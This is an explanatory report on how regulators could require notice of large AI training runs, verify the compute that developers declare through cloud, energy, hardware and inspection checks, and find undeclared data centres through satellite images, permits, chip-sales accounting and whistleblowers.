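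The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the cloud proposal until 29 April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the mandate for the training reports. The 2021 order on identity checks remained in force, so that half of the proposal still had a legal basis. There is no sign that Commerce finalised either half, or that a successor in 2025 or 2026 required cloud providers to report training runs.

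### Six moments for giving notice

Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer could notify a regulator. The times are approximate and vary between companies.

| Moment | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate number of parameters, most compute available | Very uncertain estimate |
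| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Model design, rough number of parameters, amount of data | Still substantial uncertainty |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips for the run | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed large resources |
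| Completion | 2 to 6 months after the start | The exact total | Too late for precautions |

They recommend the fourth moment, when the estimate is reliable and most of the compute is still unused. The developer can also support the estimate with the number and type of chips for each stage, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest likely durations, and the assumptions behind the calculation.

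When the developer commits its chips is a good time for a detailed report, but it gives the regulator at most two weeks, which is too short to arrange tests or question the developer's security. A first warning can come earlier because it doesn't need an accurate compute figure, as long as even the developer's lowest estimate is above the threshold. The developer could send a short notice during architectural design and the full report at chip commitment, giving the regulator both time and accuracy. Some early notices would be for runs that never happen, so developers should be able to withdraw them easily.

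A cloud provider can help provide early warning because it learns of a large order when the customer signs the contract, often months before the developer has settled the design.

### Training that never quite starts

All this assumes that a training run has a clear beginning. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating an existing model. They suggest that a developer training this way give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

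The length of that period can determine when a developer has to report. Suppose a model has already taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the developer adds 3 × 10²³ every day. The total reaches 10²⁶ after 200 days. If the rule covers the next six months, the developer expects to reach only about 9.5 × 10²⁵ and has nothing to report at the outset. With a one-year period, the forecast rises to about 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the developer must give notice before the first update.

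A developer can also change its daily rate after making the forecast. A second trigger, based on the running total, would deal with this. If it were set at 80 per cent of the threshold, the notice in this example would be due on day 133, with 67 days to go. After the model passes the threshold, the developer could file again each time the total grows by half, instead of after every update.

### Quarterly filing and event-based notice compared

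Whether developers report quarterly or after a particular event can shift the report on an ordinary run by months. Suppose a developer signs a contract for a cluster on 1 February and commits the chips to a final configuration on 20 April. It trains from 1 May to 31 July, using compute at a steady rate.

The quarterly rows below follow the 2024 proposal in the Federal Register and assume that BIS sends its questions on the day it receives the notice. The event-based rows assume that the developer includes the detailed evidence in its first filing.

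| Rule | Notice due | Compute used by then | Details due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, if the run counts as planned from the contract | 15 April | None | 15 May, with 15 per cent used |
| Quarterly, if the run counts as planned from the commitment of chips | 15 July | 82 per cent | 14 August, after training has ended |
| Within three days of committing the chips | 23 April | None | 23 April |
| Within two weeks of committing the chips | 4 May | 3 per cent | 4 May |

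Quarterly filing can give the earliest notice or the latest, depending on when a company has a "plan", a term that the American proposal left undefined. An event-based rule is more predictable. Even with a two-week deadline, the longest allowed under the EU's AI Act, it gives notice before the developer has used much compute.

Event-based notice has a similar weakness if a company can argue about when it committed its chips. The rule should tie notice to acts that leave a dated record, such as signing a contract for a cluster or reserving chips for a particular job. An auditor can then compare that date with the date of the notice.

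### What a filing gives away

A start date and a planned amount of compute would help a competitor guess when a rival will release its next model. The amount of compute would also reveal the rival's budget, since a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. Utilisation shows how well a company's engineers use their chips. Spies would probably be more interested in the cluster's location and the protections around the finished model, both of which BIS planned to ask about.

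BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although companies would have sent their first notices by email. The Defense Production Act gives strong legal protection by forbidding disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence, but it does not prevent hacking.

Businesses and others had already objected when Commerce consulted on the cloud identity rules in 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters worried about the cost and about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. Some warned that the power to cut off suspicious customers would drive foreign business to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim expected the industry to react strongly to any rule that let providers see customers' data, which some cloud services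 hide even from the provider.

A narrow filing addresses several of these objections. The first notice could contain only the developer's name, the cluster, the expected dates and a range for the compute, such as 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator could still check whether the filing was plausible. A cluster with a top speed of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, running for 92 days at 40 per cent utilisation, would complete about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits the range. A provider can report customers' identities and chip-hours without seeing their data. Privacy laws such as the EU's are also a limited obstacle, because they mainly protect individuals and, as Heim and colleagues observe, the customers here are companies.

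Narrow filings don't solve the problem of customers moving abroad. For that, other countries with large data centres would need similar rules.

The developer could keep the design, the utilisation figures and the full calculation on its own premises, where the regulator could read them if something looked wrong. A break-in at the regulator would then reveal much less. A dishonest developer might alter its files before an inspection, but the regulator could detect this if the developer had sent a cryptographic fingerprint of the files with its notice. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files. It reveals nothing useful about their contents, but no longer matches if anyone changes them.

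Some of the information also becomes less sensitive with time. Erben and colleagues use Meta's published account of training Llama 3 as an example of the technical detail a notice could contain. Meta released most of that detail voluntarily once the model was finished. A government could therefore keep a notice secret during training, then publish the developer's name and the compute range when the model comes out. If the company never releases the model, the government could publish them on a fixed date.

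### The work of filing and reading

Customer checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. They also report that the 2024 federal budget provided $229 million, including money for 350 staff, for FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces those rules.

As long as the rule stays narrow, compute reporting should cost far less because it concerns so few companies. The January 2024 proposal would have made cloud providers collect details from every customer, including a start-up renting one server. That may make sense for catching hackers, who need little computing power, but it is unnecessary for finding frontier runs. Egan and Heim's version would apply the full checks only to customers near or above the threshold.

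The regulator's workload for reviewing filings is manageable too. If 15 companies, the top of BIS's 2024 estimate, each filed every quarter, the regulator would receive 60 notices a year. At 80 hours per notice, reviewing them would take 4,800 hours, or about three full-time analysts. Ten times as many filings would take about 30 people, less than a tenth of the staff in FinCEN's budget. Inspections and the search for missing filings would require additional staff.

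Finding people who can judge the filings may be harder than paying them. Egan and Heim warn that cloud providers would understand the technology much better than a new regulator, which could come to depend on the companies it supervises. They recommend bringing in outside experts. Erben and colleagues favour permanent technical staff over a committee that meets occasionally, partly because staff who see every filing learn what a normal one looks like.

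A short-staffed regulator can also waste an early notice. BIS proposed deadlines for companies' replies, but none for sending its own questions. In the first row of the timeline, a four-week delay at BIS would move the answers from 15 May to 12 June, when the developer would have used 46 per cent of its compute. The rule should set a deadline for the regulator's questions, and the government has to fund enough staff to meet it.

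## Checking what happens inside reported clusters

Even when a regulator knows where a cluster is and who uses it, the developer may understate the size of a training run there or fail to declare it. The table lists the ways to detect this, from least to most intrusive.

| Check | Data it needs | Size of the error | What it can't show | Usable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two counts of the run | Parameters, tokens, chips, hours, utilisation | Up to a factor of 2 | False figures that agree; undeclared runs | Yes |
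| Energy use | Metered electricity for the cluster | Large if the operator adapts its work | What the chips were doing | As a rough check |
| Cloud records | Chip types, chip-hours, utilisation if known | A factor of 3 if utilisation is unknown | How much of the work belonged to one run | Yes, where the law reaches the provider |
| Model performance | Test scores | A factor of 2.2 on average | Runs behind models that nobody outside can test | For spot checks |
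| Inspection | Job logs, saved copies of the model, staff | Depends on access | Work missing from the records | Yes for records; stronger methods are proposals |
| Hardware monitoring | Chip or meter readings that the operator can't falsify | A few per cent in tests, more if the operator disguises the work | Training that looks like inference | No |

### Two counts that should agree

A developer that declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, 10 per cent below the European threshold, doesn't have to notify the Commission. But as Erben and colleagues point out, the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model's training compute and energy use, and to hand over this information on request.

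The regulator can therefore ask for both of the counts described earlier, one based on the model and its training data and the other on the hardware. The developer replies that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,400 H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Both counts come to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Compute counts made in good faith for the same run differ by at most a factor of about two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Comparing the counts takes almost no effort and catches honest mistakes, such as using the chip speed for the wrong number format. It doesn't catch a developer that spends a few minutes with a calculator choosing false inputs that make the counts agree.

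Regulators should question a developer when its declared compute differs from a figure from another source by more than a factor of two, and should require it to prove its figure when the gap reaches a factor of ten. If they asked questions only at a tenfold gap, a developer could declare 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without being questioned, even if the regulator had the right figure.

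### Comparing the run with the electricity it used

Electricity use is harder to falsify if the reading comes from the supplier's meter. At the power draw given in the first section, 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, the declared 4,400 chips would use about 7.9 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, before cooling. If the meter shows 29 gigawatt-hours after an allowance for cooling, the site used more than three times as much electricity as the declared run would need. Another customer's work could account for the excess, so the reading is most useful when the meter serves only the developer's chips.

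A power meter also gives only a loose limit on the number of operations. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The regulator therefore has to allow for the most energy the declared work could have used. If the work used less, the operator could have used the difference to run undeclared work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work this leaves room for. In the worst case, a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. The worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, but a schedule the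 researchers constructed still hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity.

The limit fell to 5.9 per cent in the regulator's best case, where it could, among other things, rerun the declared work under known conditions. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work had taken place.

Even 5.9 per cent is a lot of compute on a large machine. A cluster at the proposed American threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second can perform 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. If the A100 results hold for newer chips, an operator could hide up to 3.1 × 10²⁵ of those operations, about three times the European threshold for a training run. Energy readings can therefore expose a badly wrong declaration but can't rule out undeclared work at the site.

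### A gap of 3.6 in the cloud records

Now suppose a cloud provider's records show that the developer rented 16,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.6 times the declared figure.

These records are better evidence than the developer's own counts because customers would find them very difficult or impossible to alter, according to Heim and colleagues. But converting chip-hours to FLOP gives only a rough estimate. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, which gives a range of 1.6 to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 8-bit arithmetic would double both figures. Many providers also record how hard the chips worked, which narrows the range. If the whole rental had gone into the declared run, utilisation would have been only 11 per cent.

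The 3.6-fold gap is too large for two honest counts of the same run, though well below tenfold. It doesn't prove that the declaration was false, because the provider's records cover everything the customer did. Egan and Heim estimate that a customer's total compute can be two to four times what the training itself used, so the gap could have an innocent explanation. But the developer would exceed the threshold if the true figure were just over 11 per cent higher than declared.

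The regulator should next ask four questions:

1. Which chips did the run use, on which dates, in what number format and at what measured utilisation? The declared run would fit into about 16 days on all 16,000 chips, or 60 days on 4,400 of them.
2. What was the other 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for, and does any of it belong in the training total?
3. Do the provider's daily records of chip use and network traffic fit the developer's answers?
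4. Did the developer do any of the training elsewhere, on its own chips or with another provider?

The answer to the third question will probably settle the matter. If most of the chips ran many small jobs that started and stopped at different times, the developer's account of its experiments is credible. If all 16,000 chips worked steadily and exchanged data with one another for 50 days, they probably completed a single run of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case the developer's declaration was false.

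The regulator can also count the parameters in the finished model. If there really are 100 billion, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have needed about 55 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, so the regulator would know to look for the missing 40 trillion.

A European regulator may have trouble getting the records because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud records as proof of compliance. A developer with something to hide would refuse, but once most of its competitors had volunteered, that refusal would be a reason to investigate. The method is weaker for companies that own their cloud.

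### Working backwards from a model's performance

A regulator can also test a finished model and estimate its training compute from the scores, as Epoch AI did for some of the models discussed earlier. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models declared to be well below the threshold. The method requires no confidential information about how the developer trained the model.

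If the model in the example performed like others trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would support the higher figure, because the two figures differ by a factor of 3.6 and Epoch AI's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But a developer that reported its compute honestly could get the same scores by using a better training method or distilling its model from a stronger one. The check has also become less useful as reasoning models have spread.

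It can also reveal an undeclared run, but only if the developer releases the resulting model.

### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors can look for the evidence behind a declaration. In the brief introduced earlier, the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists human-led audits as one of four ways to verify what developers do, and notes that they require some access and trust. A country can compel access by law within its borders, but rival states have to include access in their agreement.

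The most useful records are the job logs, which show what ran on which chips, and measurements of utilisation for the whole run. A full set would be enormous. Erben and colleagues report that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Averages are easier to falsify than detailed logs, so an inspector could accept them for most of the run and ask for complete logs of a few hours chosen at random.

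Inspectors could also have the developer rerun a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the model and compare the results with the original run. That would help confirm that the declared run took place, but wouldn't show that the cluster did nothing else. Methods for proving which data a developer used are less mature, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that they need further research before inspectors can rely on them.

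*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to look for undeclared work at a reported site. A device outside the operator's control would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the data centre, along with the time. If an inspector later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic. The method is still a proposal, and it can't reveal computers at an undeclared site.

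Employees may know about a run that is missing from the logs. EU law already protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, so inspectors can interview staff as well as read files.

### Telling training from other work

All this is slow, and a regulator can't inspect every large cluster all the time. A system that automatically recognises training and alerts the regulator to undeclared runs would help.

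Heim and colleagues describe signs cloud providers could look for without reading customers' code. In a large pre-training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in recognisable patterns and have little contact with the internet. In interviews, six providers said they often collect this kind of information to improve their services.

One classifier that Heim and colleagues cite was 95 per cent accurate, but it only distinguished between AI workloads using ten different model designs. Researchers had mostly generated the data themselves on a few hardware set-ups, whereas real customers are more varied. If a provider checked 1,000 innocent jobs a year and wrongly flagged 5 per cent, it would report 50 of them to the regulator. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend asking customers to declare what they are running, and investigating when the classifier's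 result is uncertain or doesn't match the declaration.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings from Nvidia chips can reveal training. They took nine readings a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Judging 30 seconds at a time, their classifier identified whether a chip was training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, missing about 1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of the other work. A day has 2,880 such periods, so if the false alarms were evenly spread, a chip doing only other work would cause about 88 a day. A regulator would have to combine results over longer periods and many chips before acting.

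Operators can disguise training as other work, though this usually slows the training. Rahman and Tajdari tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds, retraining it on the results. Against the hardest disguises it hadn't been trained on, it detected only 43 to 87 per cent of the training. On machines with several chips, it detected at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging because frontier runs need many chips, but the largest machine they tested had only eight.

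An operator that controls the software could also send false readings, so other researchers have measured the chips from outside. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier used these to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the parameters.

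Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. They warn that they tested only one chip, and that the regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence at the site.

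A different approach is to record the work an operator is allowed to do and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on recordings of inference and idle chips. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of short samples of training, including samples disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 16,000 chips would raise about 44,000 false alarms a day. Another serious weakness is that if the operator secretly trains while the regulator is making the reference recording, the detector may accept training as normal from then on.

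### One meter for a whole site

A regulator could measure the power draw of the whole data centre instead of putting a probe on every chip. During a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second. Their power draw rises and falls with this cycle, whereas power use during inference is less regular.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so ordinary monthly electricity readings would not work.

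In tests, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. But a regulator has months to catch a long run, and over a full day the method still caught 87 per cent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. The disguise also required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If that held at the frontier, a run that normally takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3.9 × 10²⁵, which would give developers a strong reason not to use the disguise. However, the 93 per cent figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, so nobody knows whether it holds at the frontier.

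The larger doubt is that the power readings came from a simulation rather than a real data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves. Other work with a regular cycle can set off the detector, and equipment that smooths a site's power use can weaken the signal. The method also doesn't measure the size of a run, so if a site has permission for small training jobs, the regulator still has to find out whether the one it detected was small.

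All these detectors depend on training and inference looking different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as developers' methods change. Reinforcement learning already causes a version of this problem. While the model is generating its own training data, a detector could correctly label the work as inference, even though Erben and colleagues would count it as training.

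### Chips that keep their own records

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips log their own activity. Inspectors would regularly examine the logs, and governments would track the supply of chips so that inspectors knew which ones to check. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be highly effective against both under-reporting and undeclared runs, but they say the technology isn't available yet and that using it worldwide would need cooperation between governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers.

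It is hard to make the logs trustworthy when the operator owns the chip. Rahman and Tajdari's system requires the chip to protect its readings from tampering, sign them so that nobody can replace them on the way to the regulator, and confirm that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues say that the protected readings and verified monitoring software needed for this do not yet exist. FlexHEG, a more ambitious design, would let chips prove that they had not performed certain operations, but it is at an early stage.

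Some current chips support confidential computing, which can run an agreed test on private data and reveal only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says this already allows some forms of verification, but probably wouldn't withstand every state determined to break it. The Board also describes power meters and network monitors that operators could add to existing machines. These would detect tampering and send readings to an outside verifier, though they couldn't show what the chips were computing.

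Experts disagree widely about whether new hardware could support verification between states. In the estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts think it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it's impossible. Even if the optimists are right, the chips already in data centres would lack the new features, so regulators would need external meters and cloud records for as long as developers could still train on those chips.

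## Finding clusters that nobody reported

All of those checks start from a site the regulator already knows about. An unreported cluster still leaves traces, because its owner has to buy chips, house and power them, and hire people to run them.

| Source | Smallest site it is likely to reveal | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and grid applications | Depends on local rules | Before or during construction | Chips in an existing building |
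| Satellite images | About 10 megawatts | From the clearing of the land | Existing buildings; sites with no visible cooling |
| Electricity records | About 10 megawatts | Once the chips are running | Sites with their own power plant |
| Chip sales | Any large purchase from a known seller | Around three months before the chips run | Resale and smuggling |
| Company accounts | A site that is large beside the company's other spending | Up to a year or more after the purchase | One purchase among many |
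| Employees and intelligence | Any size | Unpredictable | Projects with few insiders |

### Satellite images

From above, a data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this equipment becomes harder to recognise as sites get smaller. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

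One analysis concludes that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts. Its main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than public researchers can.

A cluster of H100s at the 2024 American threshold would draw about 50 megawatts, five times this limit. But the lower threshold worked out earlier, which would cover every place where a reportable run could happen, is about 8,000 H100s, which would draw only 8 megawatts. A regulator that adopted it would require reports on sites it couldn't reliably find from space. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a cluster at either threshold will fit into a smaller site over time.

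Satellites can reveal a new data center while it is still being built. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new roofs, so a regulator could question the owner well before the site opens.

An owner who installs chips in an existing building gives no such notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Many could house AI chips, though cooling equipment might still distinguish the ones that do.

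### Epoch AI's map of data centres

The main public test of how much an outsider can find is Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's researchers work in five steps:

1. They collect candidates from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media.
2. They look for each site in satellite images, checking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. If that fails, they search permits for an address.
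3. They compare images from different dates to see when the owner cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling.
4. They count the cooling units and fans, and use the specifications of similar equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw.
5. They convert that power into computing speed. If they don't know which chips are there, they assume the ones the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

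The fourth step has worked well where the researchers could check it. They calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha. A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to about 212 megawatts. At other sites, their estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference figure, although they had adjusted their model to fit those figures. They have also made at least one large mistake, at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

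At its launch in 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46 per cent. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the capacity of the mapped sites with its own estimate of chip sales. These two figures aren't fully independent, because the researchers often infer a site's chips from what they think its owner bought.

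Owners may not have tried to hide the unmapped half. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and says that many below 100 megawatts may be missing. A cluster at the 2024 American threshold could draw 50 megawatts, so it could be missing from the map simply because of its size.

The map is a weaker test of whether anyone could find a deliberately hidden site, because the researchers mostly start from places that somebody has already mentioned. They did find Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's. They also found Amazon buildings in a Mississippi county because they looked like others in Indiana, but only after reading that Amazon was building in that county. None of these companies was trying to hide its sites. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, so even a large site may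 lack the most important clue.

Others would find it hard to repeat this work from public sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately.

A regulator could still use the map to estimate how complete its register is. Suppose the register lists 60 sites above the threshold and the map lists 50, of which 40 are also on the register. The register then contains 80 per cent of the mapped sites. If it contains the same share of all sites, there are 75 in total, and five of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because owners who announce their sites are also more likely to report them.

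### Permits and electricity records

Owners usually have to deal with local officials long before a data centre opens. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so they normally need a permit, and the application may state how many there are and how powerful each is. Grid operators can learn of a project even earlier. In 2024 the American grid operator MISO published a list of large new customers, many of them data centres.

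These records are most useful together. Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Outsiders have to rely on what each local government chooses to publish. A national regulator could require local authorities and grid operators to pass on every data-centre application above, say, 10 megawatts, and check the applicants against its register.

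Once the chips are running, the electricity supplier can look for customers that use a lot of power steadily, day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each, which is more than a threshold cluster of H100s needs. Electricity records therefore give the regulator a list of places to ask about or visit. They are almost no help in finding very small sites, because a site drawing 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of similar commercial customers.

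A site with its own power plant may not appear in the electricity supplier's records. But gas turbines need an air permit, so a site that uses them would still appear in permit records.

### Matching chips sold with chips declared

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should track chips instead of data centres. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. A search that starts from sales doesn't depend on the size or appearance of the building. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

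remainder = chips sold − chips declared − chips retired

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether its country has any undeclared clusters. It converts everything into H100-equivalents and gets these invented figures:

| | Best estimate | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to buyers in the country | 2,000,000 | ±100,000 |
| Declared by owners | 1,800,000 | ±36,000 |
| Retired | 80,000 | ±40,000 |
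| Remainder | 120,000 | ±176,000 |

The remainder would fill two clusters at the 2024 American threshold, which is about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. But if the errors are all in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 296,000 chips, enough for nearly six such clusters. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely error falls to about ±114,000. In that case, the regulator can be fairly confident that some chips are missing from the declarations, but has little idea how many.

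Even a precise remainder wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the law. Owners of clusters below the threshold don't have to declare them, so the missing 120,000 chips could belong to 1,200 universities and firms with 100 each. Some newly sold chips may also not be installed yet. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between sale and use, so the regulator should compare declarations made in December with sales up to the end of September. If the country bought 200,000 chips from October to December, ignoring the delay would more than double the remainder.

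Retirements are the easiest figure to falsify, because an owner can claim to have scrapped chips that are running somewhere else. A rule could require owners to prove that they destroyed or sold the chips, and to name the buyer of any they sold.

The regulator would learn more by comparing sales and declarations buyer by buyer. If a seller's invoices show that one company bought 60,000 H100s, and that company has declared nothing, the regulator can ask where the chips are despite the uncertainty in the national total. With serial numbers, it could also ask about particular chips, including any that had changed owners.

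The best public figures are much less precise than such a register would be. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but around a million of these 4.5 million chips. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a million would fill about 20 clusters at the American threshold.

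Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are, and sales records can show the wrong country if the chips were smuggled. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024.

Missing chips may be inside a declared data centre. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) points out that an operator could put extra chips in a declared server room, keep them in a room that supposedly has none, or move them during an inspection. Satellite images would not help, so inspectors would have to count the chips and search the rest of the building. For undeclared buildings, Baker suggests watching purchases of the other equipment that data centres need.

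### Company accounts

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a 50-megawatt cluster costs about $1.9 billion, including $1.3 billion for servers and networks. A start-up could hardly leave that out of its accounts, but a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres could easily include it in a larger total.

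Published accounts rarely show what equipment a company bought or where it is installed, and they may appear a year after the purchase. An investigator with access to the company's books can find out much more by checking invoices, electricity bills and equipment lists against the register. Companies also volunteer some details. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in a report on the company's social and environmental impact.

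### Employees and intelligence

People who work on an undeclared cluster can reveal it whatever its size, and they may know what it is for. The secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each employee independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the cluster in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent with 20 employees and 87 per cent with 200. A military project would be much less likely to be exposed, because it can select staff for loyalty and punish leaks severely.

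Besides legal protection, which makes reporting less dangerous, governments can offer whistleblowers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Under a similar scheme, a whistleblower would receive €1.5 million to €4.5 million from the EU's €15 million fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million would provide at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The $10,000 fine behind the 2024 American proposal would provide at most $3,000. A government that wants to use rewards therefore needs either larger penalties or a separate fund.

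In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report violations of chip export controls. It would not cover a company that bought its chips legally and failed to declare them.

Intelligence agencies can look for unreported clusters by intercepting communications, recruiting informants and combining what they learn with satellite images. Outsiders can't tell how small a cluster agencies can find this way. An agency may also withhold what it knows from the regulator to protect its source.

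### How much a state could hide, and for how long

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 give more evidence about how much computing power a state could hide than about how long it could hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner tries to hide them, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that the uncertainty is large. The upper part of the range is above the American cluster threshold.

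The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The estimate assumes that they jointly control the supply of new chips, have access to sellers' customer records and audit each other's data centres. The other 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips.

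The group also calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This calculation doesn't estimate how long the project would stay secret. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group describes its modelling of secret projects as substantially uncertain and says its members had different intuitions. Without an agreement, governments would have far less access, so they should expect to trace less than 98.5 per cent of a country's computing power.

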